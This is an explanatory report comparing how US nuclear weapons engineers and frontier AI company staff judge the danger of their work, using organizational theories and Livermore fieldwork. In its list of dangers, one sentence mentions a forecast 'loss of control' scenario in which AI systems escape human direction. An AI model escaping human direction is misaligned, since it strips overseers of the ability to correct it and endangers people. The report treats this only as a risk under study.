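# How engineers in weapons programs and technology companies judge the danger of what they build

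## The two kinds of workplace and the dangers in question

Engineers who design nuclear weapons and engineers who build commercial technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), both make things that many outsiders fear. They usually know more about the hazards than anyone else and are often the first to see something go wrong, so regulators and the public depend a good deal on their judgment. This report covers how each group judges the danger of its own product and which features of a workplace lead staff to treat that product as hazardous. Most of the evidence on weapons comes from the United States, and very few researchers have asked both groups the same questions.

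If a survey asked weapons workers and AI researchers whether their work was dangerous, they could be answering about different events. A technician at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle US warheads, might worry a lot about dropping a component and hardly at all about a president ordering a strike. An AI researcher might fear that a future system will kill millions of people but see no hazard in their daily office work.

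### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is an accident while people handle or operate what the engineers built. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the independent federal body that inspects and advises on safety at US defense nuclear sites. Its letter to the energy secretary (DNFSB, 2025) describes possible accidents at Pantex, ranging from an unintended nuclear detonation to a cloud of fine plutonium particles. On the technology side, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

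Other harm builds up slowly, among workers and neighbors. The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for bombs, and The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) describes it as the most contaminated site in the Western Hemisphere. In a smaller and less visible case from the AI industry, contract workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. Some later spoke of lasting distress.

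Using the product can also cause harm, whether or not it is used as its makers intended. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 worked as designed. Defenders of today's arsenal would say that its purpose is deterrence, which succeeds only if nobody fires. With AI, the usual worry is that a customer or a thief will misuse the system. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, begins its table of example risks with biological weapons developed with an AI system's help.

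The last danger is a failure that the makers cannot stop once it has begun. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and nobody could stop it. The AI counterpart in the table by Wasil and colleagues is "widespread loss of control", in which AI systems escape human direction, with human extinction as a possible result. Loss of control on that scale has been forecast but has not happened.

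Official papers on the two sides tend to cover different parts of this list. The Board oversees the safety of the facilities, and according to DNFSB, the law leaves the safety of the weapons themselves outside its jurisdiction. Its letters therefore focus on radiation doses, fires, explosives and faulty parts. None of the eight AI risks that Wasil and colleagues tabulate concerns injury to a developer's own staff, though they offer the table only as an illustration. What the writers were assigned to cover explains part of why, in these documents, weapons people seem to fear accidents and AI people seem to fear catastrophe.

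### Belief, conduct and rule

Engineers' beliefs about a danger, their actions in response to it, and the rules they work under are separate, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Belief here means risk perception, or how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, rather than a measured or calculated risk. Regulators of US power reactors, for example, want designers to show that damage to the reactor core is expected less than once in 10,000 years, and engineers calculate that frequency from models of how equipment fails. Wasil and colleagues also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 percent. That estimate is a personal judgment, because there is no record of past failures from which to calculate it. The same is true of estimates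 of the chance of nuclear war.

Believing that the danger is serious also doesn't determine what a person does about it. In the year Amodei gave that estimate, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to warn of extinction risks. Amodei went on running a company that builds the technology, presumably because the two disagreed about what a worried person should do.

A routine procedure in the weapons complex shows how all three can differ. When a part fails to meet its design requirements, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts, analyze the deviation. If they conclude that it won't harm quality or safety, they approve an "engineering authorization" and the part can go into a weapon. If one engineer doubts the analysis but says nothing, the paperwork still complies with the rule and the engineer appears to agree. An inspector who read the form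 would not learn of the doubt. Such silence is a real possibility, since several Sandia employees told the Board's investigators that they feared retaliation for raising concerns.

Safety rules can also change without any change in the hazard. According to DNFSB (2026), a letter to Congress, federal officials approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two parts of the Pantex site. There may be sound technical reasons for the exemptions, though the government refused the Board's request for the supporting reviews. But the exemptions are not evidence that the work became safer or that the people doing it feel safer.

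### How the United States organizes its weapons work

The Defense Department builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and tells the Energy Department what warheads it needs for them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the Energy Department in 2000, is responsible for the warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists eight main sites: three laboratories, four production plants and a test site in Nevada. The government owns all eight and contractors run them. About 2,000 federal employees, a number that Congress caps, oversee more than 60,000 contractor staff. The table shows the staff numbers alongside the companies and universities behind each contractor, which are taken from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

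| Site | Main weapons work | Staff, 2025 | Behind the contractor, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nuclear design, some production | 12,800 | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Nuclear design | 8,600 | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Design of non-nuclear parts | 14,200 | Honeywell |
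| Kansas City, Missouri | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | 6,950 | Honeywell |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembly, disassembly, high explosives | 4,600 | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium and plutonium work | 6,400 | Fluor, Newport News Nuclear |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Uranium components | 6,800 | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC |
| Nevada National Security Site | Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | 3,240 | Honeywell, Jacobs, HII Nuclear |

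Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire it, and Kansas City makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear components in the stockpile. Some of those components exist to keep a weapon from going off while people work on it. They often reach Pantex already sealed, so the workers who handle the explosives there usually cannot inspect these parts and have to rely on the checks in Kansas City and the analysis at Sandia when they judge the danger.

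This kind of contracting dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. According to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the government sets the objectives and the contractor runs the site with "the best practices of the private sector". The government covers the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. At all eight sites, at least part of that fee depends on how well officials think the contractor has performed.

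The Safety Board is outside this chain. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, Congress created the board in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and years of putting production ahead of safety because of the urgency of the Cold War. The board has about 110 staff and keeps resident inspectors at five sites. It cannot fine anyone or shut anything down, but it can publish recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in writing.

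The Board now has trouble doing even that. Its acting chairman left in October 2025, leaving one member on a board of five (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). GAO (2025) had warned that a lone member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. The other seats were still empty in July 2026, when Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) covered the Board's complaint to Congress about access. The Energy Department had explicitly turned down eight of the Board's requests in six months. In late November the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

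### How a frontier AI company organizes its work

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They reorganize often, but they divide the work in roughly the same way. Research teams design a model and train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Product teams turn the model into something people will pay for, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or an interface that other firms use to build their own software.

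The work of a "safety team" can include several jobs. Some researchers look for training methods that make models behave as intended. Others test new models for hazardous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and others watch for abuse after release. These groups deal with different dangers on the list above, so there is no reason to expect them to agree about how dangerous the product is.

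Senior executives normally make the release decision. Safety staff give them test results and advice, and most of these companies have a published release framework, which sets out the test results or safeguards that decide whether the company may train a model further, use it or release it. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a stricter system, in which a regulator would set limits on each risk and the developer would have to show that it stayed under them.

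The two workplaces differ more in who decides whether to use or release what engineers build than they do on most points. A physicist at Livermore has no say in whether the country uses a weapon. The military deploys it and only the president can order its use, so the physicist can regard that decision as somebody else's. At an AI company, the people who build the model and the people who release it work under the same chief executive and often in the same building.

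The two workplaces also pay differently. AI company staff commonly receive part of their pay in shares or rights to shares, so a successful release can make them richer, which may affect how they judge its risks. A warhead program has no share price, but the contractor's fee gives its managers a financial interest in the government's opinion of their work.

### Why "weapons against commercial" is not a clean contrast

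Both groups include people who work for commercial companies. Honeywell, through subsidiaries, runs both Sandia and the Kansas City plant, which together employ about 21,000 people, a third of the staff in the table. The laboratory that decides whether an off-specification part is acceptable therefore has the same corporate parent as the factory that made it, though NNSA has separate field offices to oversee them.

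Honeywell's business extends beyond weapons. Its March 2026 announcement about speeding up defense production advertised building automation and industrial controls alongside its aerospace business (Honeywell, 2026). The aerospace business separated on June 29, and the remaining company became Honeywell Technologies (Honeywell Aerospace, 2026). Eight days later, the Energy Department's list still showed both contracts under the old name, Honeywell International.

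Technology companies also supply weapons programs and the military. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are to build two supercomputers for Los Alamos (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*), and Nvidia also sells the chips on which many commercial AI models run. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An engineer at any of these firms may work on consumer and military products in the same week, or may not know whether a product will have a consumer or military use.

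Both kinds of workplace face pressure to deliver. The Cold War plants put production ahead of safety even though warheads had no commercial market. If researchers find a difference between a weapons laboratory and an AI company, the type of product could explain it, but so could ownership, inspection, secrecy or how close the staff are to the decision to use what they make.

### Safety culture and whistleblowing

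Much of the vocabulary for comparing workplaces comes from civilian nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the response of staff at every level. It said that following good procedures mechanically was not enough. It also predicted that everyone in the business would reply to this description, "But this is what we do already".

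More definitions have appeared since. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that there is no universal definition. For both weapons sites and AI companies, a useful definition is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards and the people who report them. Assessors cannot observe safety culture directly. The IAEA's advisers proposed looking for tangible signs of it, but a workplace could show those signs without having much of a safety culture.

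How an organization treats people who report hazards matters most when they go over their manager's head. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing outside one's chain of command, to an internal office, a regulator or the public. A Sandia engineer who tells a supervisor about a bad part is doing the job, but becomes a whistleblower by going to the laboratory's ethics office, the Energy Department's Employee Concerns Program or the Safety Board, which accepts confidential reports from anyone. The Board's *Addressing Safety Allegations from Workers and the Public* gives an example from Pantex, where employees complained of lax discipline in work on nuclear explosives, poor training, excessive overtime and their managers' attitude to safety. The Board looked into the complaints and wrote to the Energy Department, which then improved the training, according to the Board.

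## What theories of organizations predict

The Pantex employees who complained to the Safety Board evidently saw more danger in their work than their managers did. Sociologists and economists have several explanations for disagreements like that. Most are theories of why organizations fail, so they only indirectly imply what staff believe. They also contradict one another, so evidence can count against some of them.

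### Accidents that nobody sees coming

The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 after a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

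The sociologist Charles Perrow started from this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators know more or less what can go wrong. Perrow thought that nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons had both properties, and he recommended abandoning them.

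Perrow thinks extra safety devices don't solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. They may also make people careless. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, quote Perrow's account of an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia. Operators moved a dangerous chemical into a standby tank without knowing that the tank had a heating blanket, which came on automatically. They weren't checking the right temperature gauges because they saw no need to. A couple of warning systems failed and the tank blew. The two economists suspect that the operators ignored the gauges partly because they knew how many other things had to go wrong before an accident could happen.

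Perrow's theory is about accidents, but it also implies that an engineer can know one component thoroughly and still have a poor idea of the danger, because the danger comes from combinations of components. A Pantex technician who handles a sealed part is in roughly that position, as is an AI tester who knows how a model scores on a test but not how it will behave once customers connect it to their own software.

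Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the same complaint about the AI industry, where they see companies treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety. They argue from past disasters and did not measure what AI staff believe. They also refuse to discuss risk from hypothetical future systems, so they offer little help with the loss-of-control scenarios that worry some AI researchers most. Unlike Perrow, they conclude from Chernobyl, Challenger and other cases that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. If that is right, engineers' warnings are more useful than Perrow's theory suggests.

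### Organizations that worry on purpose

Some organizations run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied several of these high-reliability organizations, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electrical grid, partly in reaction to Perrow. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a short note by a computer scientist, lists the habits these researchers found.

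Staff in these organizations study every near miss, and they treat a period without failures as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They bring in people with different training so that an odd reading gets more than one interpretation. A small group keeps track of what the whole system is doing at any moment. Teams practice handling surprises. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and staff share news of an anomaly with the whole organization in the hope that it reaches someone who understands it.

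In a workplace like this, staff should be worried most of the time, and more worried after a year without incidents. This makes surveys hard to interpret. If plant workers reported a lot of concern about accidents, the plant might be dangerous, or it might be well run, with managers who had trained everyone to look for trouble. Under this theory, low concern would be a bad sign whatever the plant's accident record.

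The lesson may not carry over to weapons or AI. The researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so they could not show that the same habits were missing in organizations with bad ones. Carrier crews also launch and recover aircraft many times a day and see many small failures they can learn from, while nobody gets that kind of practice with accidental nuclear detonations. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of nuclear weapons accidents and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's.

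An organization may also adopt these habits too late, after a disaster. Dietterich, citing the defense writer Paul Scharre, says that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a setting where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. One such setting is a confrontation with someone believed to be armed, in which a police officer has no time to check whether a face-recognition alarm is false.

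Giving people the power to halt operations may be the hardest practice for an AI company to copy. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the industry's weaknesses. They point out that allowing people to raise concerns does little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to let such a concern decide the matter.

### How a warning becomes routine

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. Much of the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how they came to accept the damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

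Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers first found that gas had eroded one. Their tests and calculations suggested that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and there was a backup ring behind it. So they classed the damage as an acceptable risk and recorded their reasons, and the shuttle flew again.

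The next time engineers found damage to the sealing rings, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. It was within that range or only a little outside it, so they repeated the analysis and widened the range, a little further each time. By 1985, gas had burned through a primary ring and reached the backup, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold for the rings to seal properly, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, because by then the damage seemed normal to them.

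Benoît and Dubra modeled the idea mathematically. In their model, a decision-maker does not know the true probability of a dangerous event and revises an estimate of it after each period. Every period without an event lowers the estimate, and under fairly ordinary assumptions the decision-maker then spends less on prevention.

How far an estimate of danger falls when nothing goes wrong depends on how firmly the person held it. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an event at 1 percent, with as much confidence as if she had seen 10 events in 1,000 periods. She tells a plant operator the figure but cannot pass on all the experience behind it, so he holds it only as firmly as someone who has seen one event in 100 periods. After another 100 periods without an event, her estimate falls to 10 in 1,100, or about 0.9 percent, while his falls to 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. Both reasoned correctly from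 the same initial estimate, but he now thinks the plant is about half as dangerous as he did before.

Official inquiries describe something very similar. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated Three Mile Island, wrote that after years without public injuries the belief in the safety of nuclear plants "grew into a conviction". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the *Challenger* commission, found that reviewers took each successful flight as evidence that it was safe to accept the same risk again. But Benoît and Dubra also raise a difficulty for Vaughan, because people ought to worry less when things keep going well, at least up to a point. Without an independent measure of the risk, nobody can be certain that a particular decline in care has gone too far, and the label "deviance" may fit only after an accident.

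Vaughan also used the idea of structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps information from people even when nobody hides it, to explain why the people at the top did not see the problem. An engineer may have forty pages of test data and several private doubts. The engineer's manager gets a summary, and the manager's manager gets one line on a list of accepted risks. People in other specialties see that line too, but they lack the training to question it. Outside regulators often depend on the organization for their information, so they get much the same summary.

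Doubts could easily disappear in this way in Sandia's engineering authorizations, the forms that allow an off-specification part into a weapon. Deliberate secrecy in weapons work can only add to the problem. AI companies also condense a lot of testing into a short recommendation for executives, though they have had much less time for deviations to become normal.

Vaughan's account implies that concern falls as people repeatedly see things go well, so a new employee should be more alarmed than a veteran by the same defect. It also implies that engineers' remaining doubts are gradually lost as reports pass up to management, so a survey of managers would miss them.

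### Who has doubts about a technology

Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, reached a related conclusion from the history of nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and senior defense officials to study how people came to know how accurate a missile was.

Nobody can test a missile on its wartime route. American crews fired test missiles from California at a target area in the Pacific, but in a war with the Soviet Union the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity pulls on them slightly differently. Engineers had to infer performance on the wartime route from the Pacific tests, and they knew how much judgment that took, while a general or a program manager usually saw only the resulting figure.

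People who disliked missiles had good reason to ask about the inference. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, was a long-standing skeptic and made missile accuracy a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post about one of MacKenzie's essays. Supporters of bombers had similar motives because bombers competed with missiles for money.

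In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) sketched a curve showing how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from it. In his sketch, doubt is fairly high among the people who make the technology, lowest among managers and users who are committed to it, and highest among opponents and supporters of a rival technology. He called this pattern the certainty trough, and he considered the common expectation that insiders feel confident and outsiders feel afraid an oversimplification. No measurements support the exact shape of his curve.

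The shuttle program is an example of the left half of the curve. It had 24 successful launches before the *Challenger* accident. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

The trough is harder to apply to fear because MacKenzie's interviewees were arguing about whether a missile would hit its target, and someone can be sure that it will and be terrified of it for that reason. Doubt and fear go together when the question is whether a safety device will work, but in much of the debate about AI, some of the most worried people are the ones most confident that the technology will become very powerful.

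Some people are also hard to place on the curve. A Pantex technician helps make a warhead but mostly works with parts that other people designed, so she could count as a maker or a user. An AI researcher builds models and may also spend all day using them to write code. If we place such people only after hearing their opinions, the trough will fit any survey.

### Choosing what to believe about a dangerous job

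The explanations so far concern what people can see from their position. George Akerlof and William Dickens suggested in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) that people also choose what to believe. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I took a job that could kill me". According to a summary by the free-market think tank FEE, they argued that higher wages attract workers to hazardous jobs, and that these workers then persuade themselves the jobs are safe and don't buy safety equipment when it later becomes available.

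A simplified version of the argument, which may differ in detail from the published equations, needs five quantities:

- *q*, the true probability of an accident, here 0.01
- *b*, the probability that the worker chooses to believe
- *A*, the cost of an accident to the worker, here 100
- *S*, the price of equipment that prevents the accident, here 0.5
- *F*, the cost of the fear that a worker with an accurate belief would feel

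We assume that the cost of fear rises in proportion to belief and equals *F* × *b*/*q*. We also assume that buying the equipment does not remove the fear, because the worker still has to think of the job as dangerous.

If we ignore fear, the equipment is worth buying, because it costs 0.5 and prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now suppose the worker can choose his belief, *b*. If he chooses *b* = 0, he feels no fear and sees no reason to buy the equipment, so he bears the expected loss of 1. He will buy it only if the loss he expects, *b* × 100, is at least 0.5, so he has to believe the risk is at least 0.005, which is half the true risk. At that belief, fear adds half of *F*, and his total loss is 0.5 + 0.5*F*.

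Denial costs less than buying when 0.5 + 0.5*F* is greater than 1, that is, when *F* is greater than 1. At *F* = 0.4, buying costs 0.7, so the worker buys. At *F* = 2, buying costs 1.5, so he is better off in denial, even after counting the accidents. If he had to believe in all of the danger or none of it, rather than half, buying would cost 0.5 + *F*, and denial would cost less once *F* passed 0.5.

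The same calculation also provides an argument for safety laws. If the law makes everyone use the equipment, the worker pays 0.5 and can go on believing that the job is harmless. He is safer than a worker in denial and calmer than one who bought the equipment by choice. So if an inspector finds good equipment and unconcerned workers, the workers might be using the equipment only because the law requires it.

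Whether this describes real workers well is a separate question. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023), which develops a later theory in which beliefs follow from chosen actions, reports that Akerlof and Dickens pointed to well-educated employees who handled dangerous chemicals and badly underestimated the risk. It also cites research from the COVID-19 pandemic in which employees' beliefs about the safety of going back to work tended to match what they wanted to do.

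However, in a study of 496 workers described in Econlib's encyclopedia entry on job safety, the higher the injury rate in an industry, the larger the share of its workers who called their jobs dangerous. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites the same pattern from Viscusi's earlier work, so both sources may describe the same finding. This pattern rules out complete denial by everyone, but workers can know that mining is more dangerous than sewing and still underestimate the danger of both.

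People who aren't afraid of explosives are also more likely to apply for a job at Pantex, and workers who become afraid may leave. The remaining staff would be calm even if nobody had become less afraid. *Type Indeterminacy*, a 2006 paper that proposes a mathematical model of preferences, describes a comparison that would help to distinguish this selection from a change in attitudes. Researchers ask one group of workers only whether they would use safety equipment. They offer a second group a choice between a dangerous job and their present safe one, then ask everyone in that group the same question, including those who turned the job down. If making the choice changes people's attitudes, a smaller share of the second group will want the equipment.

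A bigger difference between this model and these engineers is that the worker in the model fears for his own safety. A warhead designer who worries is more likely to worry about other people, and no safety equipment is for sale to protect them. Guilt might play the same role as fear, but that would extend the theory and need its own evidence.

### How denial spreads through a group

Akerlof and Dickens modeled a worker who deceives himself on his own. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asked when one person's denial makes another's more likely. In his model, a group works on a joint project and everyone receives the same good or bad news about it. After bad news, each person can face it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. People care about the final result, but they also enjoy anticipating a good one and suffer from dreading a bad one.

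Whether people join their colleagues in ignoring bad news depends on how the colleagues' optimism affects the rest of the group. If it still does some good after bad news, as when bank staff keep making ordinary safe loans in a mild recession, the news is less frightening and easier to face. But when optimism makes a bad situation worse, the truth becomes more painful the more colleagues ignore it, and people are more tempted to ignore it too. Bénabou called this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

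He also worked out when a group can settle into either habit. Write *q* for the probability of good news, *G* for the project's value after good news and *L* for its loss after bad news. Let *k* be the share of each person's result that depends on the others. Both shared realism and shared denial can then sustain themselves, for some strengths of hope and dread, if

(1 − *q*) × (*G* + *L*) < *k* × *L*

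The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues' delusions do to each person. Suppose good news has a probability of 0.9, and the project is worth 4 after good news and −6 after bad. The left-hand side is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the condition holds when *k* is more than 1/6.

In one example, *k* is one half, carrying on takes 1 unit of effort from each person, and feelings about the future count for 0.8 as much as the future itself. If bad news arrives and everyone else faces it and stops, a person who also faces it gets a payoff of 0, while one who denies it gets −0.8. If everyone else denies the news and carries on, facing it gives −5.4 and denying it gives −4.6. In both cases the person does best by copying the others, so the same group could either face the news or deny it, depending only on what its members expect of each other.

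Some of Bénabou's evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people revised their beliefs about their own intelligence or looks less after bad news than after good. Evidence from inside organizations is thinner, and he acknowledged that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm. He did cite research on the housing bubble of the 2000s, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They put their own money into the market their work depended on, so many probably believed in it. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar case at Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The risk department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

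Bénabou expected denial to be worst in ventures with new and complex technology, a potential for profit and a small chance of disaster, and among people who have a lot at stake and few ways to leave. Frontier AI companies closely match the first part of that description. Their staff often hold shares, but they can usually find another job. Weapons laboratories offer no shares, and a specialist in warhead design has very few other places to work. It is hard to tell from the model alone which group should be more prone to denial.

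Bénabou showed that realism and denial should both spread from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than the reverse. Anthropic's chief executive talks openly about the chance of catastrophe, so this theory predicts that its staff will worry too, and the company does not seem to be in denial about that risk. Its staff could still be in denial about something else, such as whether their own work makes catastrophe less likely.

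The model also explains why an organization might protect dissenters before bad news arrives. Once it arrives, everyone may prefer to ignore the person who brings it. Just appointing an official skeptic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the team knew the objections were part of the procedure.

### Predictions that evidence could test

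The theories disagree most clearly about whether the people closest to dangerous work fear it more or less than others do, and about what happens when outsiders inspect it. None of the theorists set out to predict how inspection affects workers' fears, so the predictions in the right-hand column of the table are inferred from the mechanisms the theories describe.

To test these predictions, a researcher has to ask makers, managers and outsiders about the same danger. A 1993–94 survey that included laboratory scientists is one of the few sources that might help. The best evidence on the effect of inspection would come from the same staff before and after inspectors arrived, with a way to tell whether they saw more danger or were only more willing to report it.

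| Theory | Do people closest to the work fear it more or less? | Does outside inspection raise or lower concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | No clear direction, since they know their own part but not the combinations | Lowers it, if staff treat inspectors as one more backup |
| High-reliability research | More, in a well-run organization | Raises it, or keeps it high |
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Less, as uneventful years pass | Raises it, but only if inspectors have their own information |
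| Certainty trough (MacKenzie) | Makers doubt more than managers and users, and less than opponents | Raises it among managers, if inspectors pass on the makers' doubts |
| Individual denial (Akerlof and Dickens) | Less, once they have taken the job | Leaves it low, even if new rules make the work safer |
| Group denial (Bénabou) | Less, if they have a lot at stake and their leaders are in denial | Raises it if staff cannot ignore the findings, though very bad news can deepen denial |

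## Fieldwork and interviews inside laboratories and companies

Several of those theories predict that people who work on a dangerous technology for years come to fear it less. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent about two years living among people who designed hydrogen bombs at Livermore and found that they did not fear the weapons. *Nuclear Rites* (Gusterson 1996) traces much of their calm to nuclear tests.

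### An outsider in Livermore

In the early 1980s Gusterson worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race, and had bad dreams about nuclear war. The campaign sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, and he was shocked to find that he liked the man. He was supposed to do his doctoral fieldwork in Africa, but his committee at Stanford let him switch to the laboratory, and he moved to Livermore in 1987.

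Gusterson had no security clearance, and as an Englishman he expected a hard time. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he got his start through an undergraduate whose father designed weapons at the laboratory. Gusterson drove over one evening just to ask whether the research was feasible. The father, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, asked if he had brought a notebook and then talked for three hours about his own life. The father led him to other people, and Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed for more names.

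Gusterson called the rest of his fieldwork "deep hanging out". In an interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he described living in three different houses with laboratory employees, going to a church every Sunday and joining the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He always told people what he was doing. One H-bomb designer wore a loincloth to a talk about the research and carried a goat's head with a rattle inside, shaking it whenever Gusterson made a point.

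By 2002 Gusterson had taped more than 100 life histories of weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002). He asked how they had chosen the work, what they thought of its ethics and how they felt about protesters. He found interviewees through people who had already agreed to talk, so he could easily have missed those who disliked the idea of talking to an anthropologist or were unhappy in their jobs. Yee's (1998) review of his book points out that it rests on interviews rather than participant observation. Gusterson could observe designers at lunch, but secrecy kept him from watching them design bombs, so he had to reconstruct the tests from what people told him.

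### How recruits became weapons scientists

Many of the designers were Democrats, although Gusterson had expected to find Reagan Republicans. Some had marched against the Vietnam War or for civil rights. About three-quarters were active Christians, mostly in moderate churches. He also met a few evangelicals who thought that designing nuclear weapons was part of God's plan to end the world in fire, and he found them the most troubling people to get to know.

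The Korean designer had joined to fight communism. Others liked the physics and the equipment, or wanted to avoid the grant proposals and tenure battles of a university career. One man had protested the war in graduate school and then found few jobs for physicists. He decided that the conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Another scientist told Gusterson that working on conventional weapons would be immoral, and that he felt more comfortable with nuclear ones because nobody would ever use them.

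So some recruits had a justification ready before they had designed anything, while others seem not to have looked for one. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, reproduces a passage in which Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement. King's impression was that most employees had needed work, got an offer at good pay and never thought much about its morality. Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia for a book published in 1990. Her extracts in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence* include an engineer who had reservations but got past them by reasoning that the Russians and the Chinese were building weapons as fast as they could, without her Christian ethics.

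Gusterson thought that life at the laboratory then changed recruits' feelings as well as their beliefs. In his words, it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". The security clearance investigation marked them as members of an elite, and daily secrecy tied them to their colleagues and isolated them from almost everyone else. They worked as apprentices to experienced designers and became full members of the group when they got a nuclear test of their own.

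### What a test did for its designers

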